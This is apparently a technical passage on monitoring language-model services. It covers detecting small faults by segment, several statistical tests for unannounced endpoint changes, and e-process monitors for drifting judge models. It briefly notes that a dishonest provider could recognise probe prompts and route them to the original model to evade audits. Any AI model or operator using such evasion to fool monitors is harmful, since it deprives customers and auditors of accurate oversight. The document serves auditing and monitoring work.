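| Only the affected ones, exact test | 100% | 23 | 50 |

When 0.8% of requests are affected, the service handles about 2,900 requests in the time it takes to collect 23 affected ones. Testing the affected requests separately therefore gives a 50% chance of detection almost sixty times sooner than testing the overall rate.

Canary deployments have the same difficulty. If a bug affects eight of 1,000 canary requests (0.8%), it adds an average of 1.6 failures to a normal count of 50, which has a standard deviation of about 7. A canary for the original deployment also would not have shown the effect of the later load-balancing change.

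Claude has millions of users, so Anthropic could probably collect 167,000 requests quickly. But the calculation also assumes, unrealistically, that the operator knows which answers failed and that the normal failure rate stays at exactly 5%.

An automatic check that flags 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 10% of good ones would flag 12.5% of answers normally and 22.5% of those the bug affects. The shift would shrink from 20 points to 10 while the noise grew. With 0.8% of requests affected, the operator would need about 1.5 million requests to detect the bug, instead of 167,000. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and this is one way noise makes a small fault much harder to find.

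Collecting more data does not solve the problem of baseline drift, because a larger sample can't distinguish a fault from a change in traffic that raises the overall failure rate by the same amount. A bug that affects 0.8% of requests raises the overall failure rate from 5% to 5.16%. Suppose that coding requests normally fail 9% of the time, other requests fail 4% of the time, and coding makes up 20% of traffic. If coding grows to 23.2% of traffic, the overall rate also rises to 5.16%, without any fault.

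### Monitoring by segment

An operator can compute the rate separately for **segments**, groups of requests that share something recorded in the log, such as the model, platform, hardware or client version. If a segment matches the requests that the fault affects, unaffected requests no longer dilute the fault's effect on the rate.

To isolate the routing bug, the log would have had to record the server group as well as the model for each request, because the 0.8% was already a share of Sonnet 4 requests alone. For the output corruption, the useful segment was the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. For the caching bug, it was sessions that had been idle for more than an hour on client versions with the bug.

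Segments also provide a better baseline. If the same model runs on TPUs and GPUs, an operator can compare the two in the same hour. If the router sends them similar requests, a change in what users ask will affect both, while a TPU fault will affect only the TPUs. Sending a fixed set of test prompts to every segment would remove differences in user traffic.

Some of these faults would be detectable without judging the quality of answers. A simple count of short requests on servers reserved for long ones would reveal the routing error. A program can also count Thai characters in answers to English prompts. The caching bug also caused cache misses, so the system had to process earlier text again instead of reusing stored results. Anthropic believes these misses explain why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A chart of cache misses by client version, restricted to sessions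 resumed after an hour, might have revealed the fault well before an evaluation of coding quality.

Testing each segment separately requires more tests, since five models, three platforms, three types of hardware and four client versions make 180 combinations. If each combination is tested hourly at a one-sided false-alarm rate of 0.135%, the operator can expect almost six false alarms a day. To keep the chance of any false alarm in one round of tests at 0.135%, the operator can divide that rate by 180. The exact test then needs 43 affected requests instead of 23 for an even chance of detection, still far fewer than the 167,000 requests needed when testing the overall rate. An operator who can tolerate some false alarms could instead control the false discovery rate across segments.

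Small segments can take a long time to reach even 43 requests. Broader segments collect requests faster but bring back some of the dilution. For example, if a fault affects one of five equally busy models on TPUs, a chart for all TPU traffic has $f = 0.2$ and needs about 270 requests.

Clustering raises all of these numbers, because requests in one conversation tend to fail together. If every conversation has 20 requests and the correlation between their failures is 0.1, the variance of the failure rate is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$ times as large, so the 167,000 requests become about 484,000. In a small segment, 23 requests might come from just two users. Sticky routing also concentrated the harm on some people while others had no trouble, so an operator should count conversations or users as well as requests.

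### Partial fixes and the next baseline

In 2025, Anthropic removed the faults one at a time. An official notice, copied in IsDown's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), announced on August 29 that a problem with Opus 4.1 had been resolved. The problem had lasted 56.5 hours, and its dates match those of the output corruption. But the load-balancing change made the routing bug worse on August 29 too, and the corruption continued on Sonnet 4 until September 2.

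On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported that two issues had been resolved, one affecting Sonnet 4 and the other affecting both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, the company added that the second issue had also affected Opus 3. A user who still got poor answers after an announced fix could have been seeing a different bug, the same bug on another model, or ordinary variation.

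Staggered repairs can also hide a remaining fault when a monitor updates its baseline. Suppose the normal failure rate is 5% and two faults each add three percentage points, bringing the rate to 11%. If the operator recalculates the limits during this period, 11% becomes the centre line. Fixing one fault then lowers the rate to 8%, which looks like a clear improvement even though the other fault remains.

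The operator should declare an incident over only when each affected segment has returned to the older, checked baseline that also guards against retraining on faults. Harmless drift may have changed normal behaviour in the meantime, so it is useful to compare the affected segments with unaffected ones. If the unaffected segments have also moved from 5% to 6%, a repaired segment at 6% may be working normally.

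A repair can hide a new fault in the overall rate. If a fault that adds three points to that rate is fixed on the same day that another of the same size begins, the rate does not change. Separate charts for each segment would show one recovering and the other getting worse, unless both faults affect the same requests.

### Linking an alarm to a deployment

When complaints rose sharply on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine. Engineers had no clear way to match reports with recent changes. A deployment record can help if it includes every change that could affect an answer: configuration, routing, system prompts and experiments as well as new models and code. Each entry needs the change's exact start and end times and the segments it could affect.

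After an alarm, the operator estimates when the shift began, for instance from the last time the CUSUM was at zero, then lists the changes near that time that could have reached the affected segment. Timing alone often leaves too many candidates. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on April 10, 2026 to 2.1.116 on April 20, or up to fifteen releases in ten days. If the estimated start could be wrong by three days in either direction, about nine releases would fall within that window.

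Comparing segments can narrow down the possible causes. A fault that appears on TPUs but not on GPUs is unlikely to come from a change to the client. Reversing the suspected change provides stronger evidence if the affected segment recovers while the others stay the same. This result can still mislead if engineers reverse several changes at once or if another fault remains.

A gradual rollout gives the cleanest comparison. If the operator assigns a random 10% of users to a new version, both groups experience the same holidays, traffic growth and changes elsewhere in the system, so a difference larger than chance would explain points to the new version. A rollout that ended too soon could still miss a fault like the caching bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. The operator should also assign versions by user, so that no one switches versions in the middle of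 a task.

Customers have less information than Anthropic about what changed. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Code releases by version and date, so a customer can link a change in its own logs to a client update. The list would not include a load-balancing change on Anthropic's servers, because that is not a client release.

The company has also made at least one deliberate change without telling users. According to Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged placing hidden restrictions on some requests about language-model research after releasing its Fable 5 model. It removed them on June 10, 2026, after two days, and an executive called the lack of disclosure a mistake. This qualifies the company's statement in April that it never intentionally degrades its models. A customer's monitor could have detected a drop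 in quality on those requests, but its scores could not have shown whether a bug or a policy caused it.

Anthropic's privacy and security controls limit when its engineers may read the conversations behind an alarm, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. These controls made the 2025 bugs harder to reproduce. The conversations that users do submit are a biased sample, because people may report Thai characters in an English answer more often than a subtle programming error.

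An operator can reduce this problem by running the scoring software inside the protected system and releasing only the counts for each segment. Engineers could then see, without reading any prompts, that cache misses had risen in one client version, for example. To find out why, they might still need an example that a user agrees to share, or a test prompt of their own that triggers the fault. Anthropic said users' specific reports helped it find the causes in both incidents.

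## Unannounced changes behind commercial model endpoints

A customer who rents a language model sends requests to an endpoint, an address that carries the model's name. The provider can change the weights, the system prompt, the inference software or the hardware without changing that name. It can also quantize the model, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money. Customers see only the model's answers, so they have a harder time detecting faults than the provider does. Anthropic's engineers took weeks to find theirs, even though they could inspect their own servers.

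### What a fixed set of prompts can reveal

The customer's own logs are poor evidence of a model change, because the answers may differ only because the questions did. A **probe set**, a fixed list of inputs that the customer sends repeatedly, removes this ambiguity by keeping the mix of requests constant. Growth in coding traffic, which raised the overall failure rate in the earlier example, would not affect a score computed from 25 fixed prompts.

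A probe set can't show how the model behaves on inputs outside the set. A one-word prompt in a fresh session would never have triggered the Claude Code caching bug. Faults that affect a small share of requests are also easy to miss. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, as in the early days of Anthropic's routing bug, there is only an 11% chance that at least one of fifteen independent probes will go there. Testing an agent's choice of tools requires separate probes. *AgentProv* (2026) uses templates that require the model to choose a tool, and compares how often the model chooses each one.

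Changes to a model's weights are easier to detect because training usually shifts the model's answers on unrelated prompts too. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3 8B on programming examples for 42 steps, then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. Their test detected the change more than half the time.

A dishonest provider could recognise the probes and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. The cheapest probes, such as the letter "x" sent every hour, are easy to recognise because few real users send such requests.

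### Comparing two samples of answers

**Model Equality Testing** checks whether an endpoint's current answers come from the same distribution as answers from a reference, which can be the published weights on a trusted computer or the same endpoint at an earlier date. In the main experiments, each source gives ten answers of at most 50 tokens to each of 25 prompts. The temperature is 1, so the model picks tokens at random according to its own probabilities.

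Two answers to the same prompt count as similar if they have the same token at many positions. Let $\bar k_{PP}$ be the average similarity of two reference answers, $\bar k_{QQ}$ that of two endpoint answers, and $\bar k_{PQ}$ that of one answer from each. The statistic estimates a distance between the two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}} = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\bar k_{PQ}$$

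Suppose reference answers agree with one another at 20% of positions, endpoint answers agree with one another at 24%, and pairs with one answer from each source agree at 20%. The statistic is $0.20 + 0.24 - 2 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. If the two sources were identical, the three averages would be about equal, so the statistic would be close to zero.

This distance depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose one model answers "yes, sir" or "no, madam" with equal probability, and another answers "yes, madam" or "no, sir" with equal probability. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the distance is zero even though the models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the measures without it have much less power in small samples.

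To find out how large the statistic gets by chance, they draw both samples from the reference and recompute the statistic 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated statistics that are at least as large as the real one. A customer who can't draw that many reference answers can use a **permutation test**, which pools the two real samples, shuffles them into two new groups of the same sizes, recomputes the statistic and repeats. If nothing has changed, the real split is equivalent to a random one, so its statistic should not be unusually large. The two approaches had similar power in the experiments.

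At the 5% significance level, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%. A watermark biases word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. The measured false-alarm rate was between 4% and 7% across eight models, but power varied widely. The test detected 8-bit quantization in 79% of runs for Llama-3 8B but in only 8% for Llama-3.1 8B, barely above the false-alarm rate. Many APIs return text without marking the tokens, so answers have to be compared character by character, which lowered the detection rate for Llama-3 8B from 79% to 30%. Collecting fifty answers per prompt raised it to 96%.

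In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 Llama endpoints from nine companies. They accepted a match to either of two standard numerical precisions. They ran each test ten times and failed an endpoint if at least half of the runs rejected it. Eleven endpoints failed, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon Bedrock. One audit with one prompt set cost less than $1.

The team did not share its results before publication, so no provider had confirmed these deviations. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantisation but passed every test. Percy Liang, who co-founded Together AI, worked on this study at Stanford. The audits compared each endpoint with published weights, so they don't show when an endpoint changed or whether it had ever matched them.

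### Tracking the probabilities of one token

An answer shows only which token the model picked, but some APIs also return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the top candidates. Of 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 710 answered a request, and 164 of those (23%) returned log-probabilities.

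The customer collects $N$ readings before and $N$ after, and averages each token's log-probability within each group. The statistic is the mean absolute difference between these averages over the $n$ tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.30 before and −0.56, −1.45 and −2.33 after, then $S = (0.06 + 0.15 + 0.03)/3 = 0.08$. A token missing from a reading gets the lowest value in that reading.

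Identical requests don't return identical log-probabilities, because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the calculation. Successive requests may also run on different chips. GPT-4.1's log-probabilities for "x" fluctuated around their averages over two weeks in August 2025, so a check for equality would raise false alarms constantly. A permutation test accounts for this noise by shuffling the readings to estimate how far apart two group averages can be by chance. A real change must be larger to be detected on a noisier server.

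To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 modified versions of each of five small open models. They report the AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher statistic than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With ten readings on each side, log-probability tracking averaged 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing and 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. Log-probability tracking reached 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights were set to zero, while Model Equality Testing reached it only when half of them were.

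Log-probability tracking could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning (further training that adjusts all the weights) on one conversation. Every method had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small add-on to the model. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step.

Monitoring with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year at the GPT-4.1 prices the paper uses, but at that rate it takes 20 hours to collect two sets of ten readings to compare. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens per request to the GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

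Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. No provider confirmed any of the 37. All but three of these changes affected models with published weights, whose users might expect the most stability. When the team asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

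### Prompts on the border between two answers

The same four researchers and two others then introduced **Black-Box Border Input Tracking**, which works without log-probabilities, in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely answer.

With two candidate tokens, the probability of the first is

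$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two tokens and $T$ is the temperature. In an exact tie, $\Delta = 0$ and $p$ is 50%. If a small change to the model moves $\Delta$ to 0.01, $p$ rises only to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at 0.001. An ordinary prompt with $\Delta = 5$ gives the same answer before and after at the low temperature. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for almost any small change grows without limit on tied prompts and falls to zero on all others.

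Exact ties should almost never happen, but servers round their numbers, and the noise from batching can tip a near-tie either way. Noise that obscures small changes in log-probabilities therefore helps to create border inputs. The method has three steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one answer.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each, and record how often each answer occurs.
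3. At every check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the new frequencies with the recorded ones.

The statistic is the total variation distance between the old and new answer frequencies, averaged over the five prompts. For each prompt, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between those frequencies. If a prompt's responses used to split evenly between two answers and the model now always gives the first, the distance for that prompt is 0.5.

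On a benchmark of modified models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, and an AUC of 0.87 when the modification was a single fine-tuning step. The claim that it costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives refers only to other methods that use text alone. The best of these, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Log-probability tracking costs about the same as the new method where log-probabilities are available.

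The costs per check below use GPT-4.1 prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens:

| | Model Equality Testing | Log-probability tracking | Border-input tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Text of the answers | Log-probabilities of the first token | First token at temperature zero |
| Requests per check | 250 on each side | 10 on each side | 15, plus a stored reference |
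| Cost per check | $0.33 | $0.0003 | $0.00025 |
| Smallest change detected | Half the weights removed (AUC 0.9) | One fine-tuning step | One fine-tuning step (AUC 0.87) |

An AUC of 0.87 is less impressive when false alarms must be rare. If the statistic followed a bell curve of the same width before and after the change, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch the change in 48% of checks, and one with a 0.1% rate would catch it in only 7%.

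Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found at least one border input on 78% of them. Their monitoring, which ran before this search, covered only 53 endpoints from a different list of 93. They checked each one once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

Only one of the eight changes has outside confirmation, and the provider had announced it. Together AI's public changelog shows that on January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model of twice the size. Two other changes affected the same DeepSeek model at two other companies, around the time Together AI replaced that model on its own service. Those companies may have replaced it too, but neither confirmed doing so.

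### Calibrating repeated checks

In Model Equality Testing, the reference answers may come from the customer's own hardware, so harmless numerical differences on the provider's servers can count as deviations. Accepting either of two precisions allows for some of these differences, but in one setting the test still rejected the full-precision model in 10% of runs at a nominal 1% level. Requiring at least half of ten runs to reject lowers that rate to about 0.2%, if the runs are independent. Gao and colleagues corrected for using three prompt sets, but not for auditing 31 endpoints or for repeating the audit later.

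*API-TAIL* (2026) widens its baseline by calibrating on a pool of ordinary endpoints, so that normal variation between deployments doesn't count as a deviation. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any ordinary endpoint. When a provider replaced the model on 10% of requests, the method detected the change with 200 queries between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts.

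A permutation test is valid only if the old and new readings are exchangeable when nothing has changed. Ten readings from a quiet night and ten from a busy afternoon may differ because of server load, so the test can flag a daily cycle as a new model. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Hourly tracking of the 189 endpoints adds up to 42.8 years, or about 375,000 comparisons. Testing each comparison at the 0.1% level would produce about 375 false alarms, ten times the number of changes reported.

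For live monitoring, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues therefore replaced the permutation test with a threshold rule. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous set, and reported a change when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Using whole days balances out the daily cycle. But $S = 1.0$ means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the sensitivity to a single fine-tuning step does not apply to the survey. They give no false-alarm rate for this rule, so it is hard to say how many of the 37 changes were real.

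This baseline can absorb a gradual change, like any baseline that follows the data. Border-input tracking keeps its original reference, so a gradual change adds up, but harmless changes in the servers add up too.

The border-input paper proves a bound on false alarms for a simpler rule, which raises an alarm whenever a token appears in only one of the two samples. With three new answers, the bound is little use. A prompt that still splits evenly between two answers has a 25% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row, and with five such prompts, the chance of at least one false mismatch is 76%. Averaging the distances works much better. All five prompts reach 0.5 by chance only once in 1,024 checks on average, but with hourly checks that is still a false alarm every 43 days for one endpoint.

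In the live test, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. This rule removes most isolated false alarms but delays detection by four days. The rule gives less protection against a lasting shift in server noise, and they did not measure its false alarm rate.

So none of the three methods has a proven false-alarm rate over months of checks. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses an e-process whose probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In simulations where 30% of requests went to a substitute model, it detected the substitution after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was another size of the same model, and 68 when it was a different model. By contrast, in two experiments in *Who Drifted* (2026), a z-test repeated after every observation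 raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams without drift. An e-process still needs a correct baseline, and would eventually flag a harmless change in the servers as a new model.

### Changes that do no harm

All these tests check only whether the outputs have changed, so they can flag a bug fix as well as a bug. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only an edit to how the provider displays tokens, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same.

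Some endpoints that failed Gao and colleagues' audit were as accurate as the original model. On 20 programming problems, Fireworks AI's version of Llama-3.1 8B was right 68% of the time, compared with 67% for the full-precision weights. Perplexity's version, which also failed the audit, was right 6% of the time. The half-precision weights, which the audit accepted, were right 39% of the time. Across pairs of versions, the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy difference, and it can't show which version is better.

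*Ventor-QTest* (2026) computes both an average difference and the size of rare extreme deviations, and finds that the two measures can rank endpoints differently. A customer who receives an alarm from a cheap probe can follow it with a larger set of tasks that have known answers, which would be too expensive to run every hour.

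## An automated judge that drifts while it measures another model

The tests in the previous section can show that a model has changed, but not whether its answers got worse. Many operators track quality by having a second language model, the **judge**, grade the answers, then plotting the average grade. The judge is often a rented model too, so its provider can change it without notice. If the average grade falls from 0.80 to 0.72, either the answers got worse or the judge got stricter. An operator who guesses wrong will roll back a product that was working or leave a fault in place.

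Yitao Li's *Who Drifted*, the June 2026 study that supplied the earlier figures on repeated z-tests, proposes a way to tell the two apart.

### Answers whose grades should not move

An **anchor set** is a fixed collection of human-graded answers that the operator sets aside before monitoring begins. At regular intervals, the current judge grades one anchor, picked at random. The anchors and their human grades stay the same, so if the average gap between the judge's grades and the human ones moves, the judge has changed. A fault in the product can't affect this gap, because the product doesn't generate the anchors. As with a probe set, changes in user traffic can't affect it either.

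The operator still needs a test that detects when the gap has changed by more than chance would explain and that stays valid after hundreds of checks.

### A fair bet against the baseline

An **e-process** treats monitoring as a series of bets that the baseline is wrong. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each observation. The factors are chosen in advance so that their expected value is at most 1 if the baseline is right. Betting against a correct baseline therefore has no expected profit, so a large gain is evidence that the baseline is wrong.

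Suppose a judge normally misgrades 5% of anchors. The operator multiplies the stake by 4.8 after an error and by 0.8 after a correct grade. If the error rate is still 5%, the expected factor is

$$0.05 \times 4.8 + 0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.24 + 0.76 = 1$$

If the first five grades are correct, the stake falls to 0.33. An error on the sixth raises it to 1.57, and two more correct grades lower it to 1.01. Two more errors raise it to 4.8 and then to 23.2. This exceeds the alarm threshold of 20, so the monitor triggers an alarm at the tenth anchor, after three errors in total.

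The threshold comes from **Ville's inequality**, which limits the probability that a fair bettor's stake ever reaches a given level. Let $p$ be the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 when nothing is wrong. An operator who stops betting when it does holds at least 20 with probability $p$, so the expected holding is at least $20p$. Because the bets are fair, the expected holding can't exceed the starting stake of 1, so $p$ is at most 1/20. In general, raising an alarm when the stake reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below $\alpha$, however often the operator looks. The true probability is usually lower, because the last factor tends to push the stake well past the threshold.

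If the judge's error rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

$$0.2 \ln 4.8 + 0.8 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.135$$

per anchor. The threshold is at $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$, so the alarm takes roughly $3.0/0.135 \approx 22$ anchors. If the judge grades one anchor for every five ordinary records, that is about 110 records. Allowing for the overshoot at the end brings the average to about 27 anchors, or 135 records.

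The size of the bet matters as much as the threshold. If the error rate rises only to 10%, the stake in this example shrinks on average, and the monitor may never alarm. A smaller bet, which multiplies the stake by 2 after an error and by about 0.95 otherwise, is also fair at a 5% error rate and would detect the rise to 10% after about 145 anchors. Because an operator doesn't know the size of a future change, Li adjusts the bet as the anchors come in, using only earlier anchors to keep it fair.

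Li also uses the size of each disagreement instead of counting errors. With the judge's grade $y$ and the human grade $h$ both between 0 and 1, the monitored score is

$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

and the baseline $q_0$ is its average over all anchors when monitoring begins. To test for a stricter judge, the factor is $1 + \lambda(q_0 - g)$, where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If people gave an answer 0.75 and the judge gives it 0.50, then $g = 0.375$. With $q_0 = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the stake grows by a factor of 1.125. Reversing the sign inside the bracket tests for a more lenient judge.

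A dataset with five grading criteria needs ten such bets, two for each criterion. Each raises an alarm at 100 instead of 10, which keeps the probability that any of the ten ever raises a false alarm at or below 10%.

This guarantee requires only that the expected factor is at most 1 whatever came before, so the scores need not be independent or normally distributed. Selecting the anchors at random meets this requirement as long as the judge is unchanged and the baseline is exact. The operator directly controls how the anchors are selected, which is rarely possible when monitoring live traffic.

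### Assigning an alarm to the system or the judge

A second monitor tracks the product. In Li's main setup, a cheap judge grades every answer, and a stronger, more expensive one grades a random 30% of them. The monitor combines these grades in a separate e-process for each pair of criterion and topic, and raises an alarm when an average falls more than 0.05 below its starting level. The anchors check the strong judge, which serves as the reference.

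A stricter judge lowers the product's grades as well as the anchors' grades, so both monitors may alarm. Li therefore gives the anchors extra time, called the guard window, after an alarm from the product monitor:

- If the anchor monitor has alarmed before the end of the guard window, the verdict is "judge".
- If the product monitor has alarmed and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".
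- If only the anchor monitor ever alarms, the verdict is "judge".

When the judge and the product both change, the verdict is still "judge", because the product's grades are no longer trustworthy. The change in the judge masks a real fault until the operator has a judge with a new baseline. A lenient judge can hide a fault more directly, by raising the grades. In one of Li's experiments, a new judge graded helpfulness 0.064 higher on average, enough to cancel a real decline of the same size.

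The rule also sets no limit on how long an anchor alarm counts. After an anchor alarm at record 100, the rule returns "judge" for a product alarm at record 1,100, even if the first alarm was false. An operator should therefore investigate every anchor alarm and then restart both monitors.

### The experiment on two datasets

Li used 1,498 assistant responses from HelpSteer2, which people had graded for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and 1,498 summaries from TL;DR, which people had graded on four criteria. The strong judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro preview and the cheap one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each simulated stream had 1,200 records, and any change occurred at record 300. Li ran 60 random seeds per condition, with 200 anchors and one anchor grade for every five records. Both monitors had a lifetime false-alarm limit of 10%.

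The judge changed in one of three ways:

- **Lenient:** Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced the original judge. Most average grades rose by 0.02 to 0.07, although the one for correctness on HelpSteer2 fell slightly.
- **Harsh:** the original judge got a prompt telling it to choose the lower grade when in doubt. Most averages fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2, and all fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR.
- **Synthetic:** Li lowered the grades by 0.25 and added noise.

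The four conditions were no change, a product fault, a judge change, and both together. Li simulated the product fault by replacing the answers in one topic with poor ones that the cheap judge had overrated.

Li compared the e-process with two older methods, using only the anchor grades. The rolling z-test compares recent gaps with the baseline after every new anchor, at the 5% level, without correcting for repeated testing. Page-Hinkley is related to CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 separate streams without drift, aiming for a 10% false-alarm rate. The last three columns show the share of judge changes detected and the median delay in records.

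| Dataset and method | False alarms without drift | Lenient | Harsh | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97%, 498 | 97%, 370 | 97%, 120 |
| HelpSteer2, rolling z-test | 75% | 73%, 130 | 73%, 138 | 73%, 40 |
| HelpSteer2, Page-Hinkley | 8% | 8%, 555 | 65%, 530 | 100%, 295 |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83%, 555 | 100%, 205 | 100%, 140 |
| TL;DR, rolling z-test | 67% | 83%, 168 | 83%, 72 | 83%, 50 |
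| TL;DR, Page-Hinkley | 3% | 40%, 550 | 100%, 248 | 100%, 165 |

The z-test is fast because it alarms readily. On HelpSteer2 it had already alarmed in 16 of the 60 runs before the judge changed, and it detected the change in the other 44 (the 73% in the table). On TL;DR it alarmed early in 10 runs and detected the change in the other 50. An operator could not distinguish these alarms from the ones on streams without drift.

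Page-Hinkley kept false alarms within its target but did badly on small changes. On HelpSteer2, it detected the lenient judge in 8% of runs, the same as its false-alarm rate. It detected every synthetic change there, slightly more than the e-process did, but took more than twice as long. Its threshold was also imprecise, because a 10% target on 60 calibration streams corresponds to only six alarms.

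The e-process missed ten of the 60 lenient changes on TL;DR, giving a detection rate of 83%. The median delay in the other 50 runs was 555 records, and the stream ended 900 records after the change, so the e-process would probably have detected some of the ten in a longer stream. The false-alarm rate of 3% corresponds to two alarms in 60 streams. This is consistent with the 10% limit, but 60 streams are too few to establish that limit without the proof.

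In the full procedure, the harsh prompt was the hardest test of the verdicts. With a guard window of 50 records, Li's rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs in which the judge had changed. This number fell to 18 with a window of 150 records and to 10 with 300. On TL;DR, where the judge's grades dropped further and the anchors raised an alarm sooner, the same three windows produced five, one and zero wrong verdicts.

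"Judge" is counted as a correct verdict here when both the judge and the product have faults. A wide window also means that an operator who sees a product alarm must wait 300 records before blaming the product. With a 50-record window and a fault only in the product, the rule returned the correct verdict in 41 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It incorrectly returned "judge" in two runs on each dataset and missed the fault in the rest.

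Li's evidence covers two real changes to one judge, both within the Gemini family. The 60 seeds reshuffle the same items, so they do not show how the method would perform on other judges or datasets.

The experiments also used stored grades, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same grade. A live judge can grade the same answer differently between calls, so the measured baseline is only an estimate. If the judge in the 5% example actually misgrades 6% of anchors, the bet is no longer fair, and the limit on the lifetime false-alarm probability rises from 5% to about 8.6%. Grading every anchor several times before monitoring begins would make the baseline more accurate.

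### The price of trusted labels

The 200 HelpSteer2 anchors need 1,000 human grades, one per criterion for each anchor, and the TL;DR anchors need 800. Both datasets came with these grades, so Li's cost figures exclude them. At $0.00156 per call to the strong judge, grading 240 anchors over a stream of 1,200 records costs about $0.37. Grading all 1,200 records with the strong judge would cost $1.87, and the full procedure costs about 64% of that.

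With 50 anchors and one anchor grade for every 20 records, the e-process detected only 7% of the lenient changes on each dataset. Under the synthetic change, this smaller budget also led the rule to attribute the change to the system in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs in which only the judge had changed. The product monitor raised an alarm long before the anchors did.

Li reduced the number of anchors and the frequency of grading together in these comparisons. Frequency probably matters more, because grading one anchor every five records produces as many observations with a set of 50 as with a set of 200. In a separate test with 200 anchors and the harsh prompt, grading one every five records instead of every 20 cut the typical delay on HelpSteer2 from 830 records to 430. A smaller set needs fewer human grades but is more likely to leave out the kind of answer on which the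 judge has changed.

An operator doesn't strictly need human grades to notice that a judge has changed. The human grades are constant, so any movement in the average gap comes from the judge's own grades, which the operator could compare with the judge's earlier grades of the same answers. In Li's data, the original judge and the lenient one gave the same helpfulness grade to only 64% of HelpSteer2 answers, so with stored grades that never vary, a direct comparison would reveal the switch within a few anchors. With a live judge, the operator would need a statistical test to distinguish a change from normal variation. The operator does need human grades to decide whether the new judge is better or worse than the old one.

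### When the anchors go stale

An anchor set goes stale when people would no longer give its answers the same grades. For example, a company might decide in July that answers about medicines must cite a source. If it updates the judge's prompt to match, the anchors set off an alarm about a change that the company wanted. If it forgets to update the judge, the judge is wrong by the company's new standard, but no alarm goes off because the judge still agrees with the old human grades.

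Anchors can also become unrepresentative. Li pools all topics in the anchor monitor, so a change that affects only the grading of code is harder to detect. If the anchor set contained no code, the monitor could not detect that change at all.

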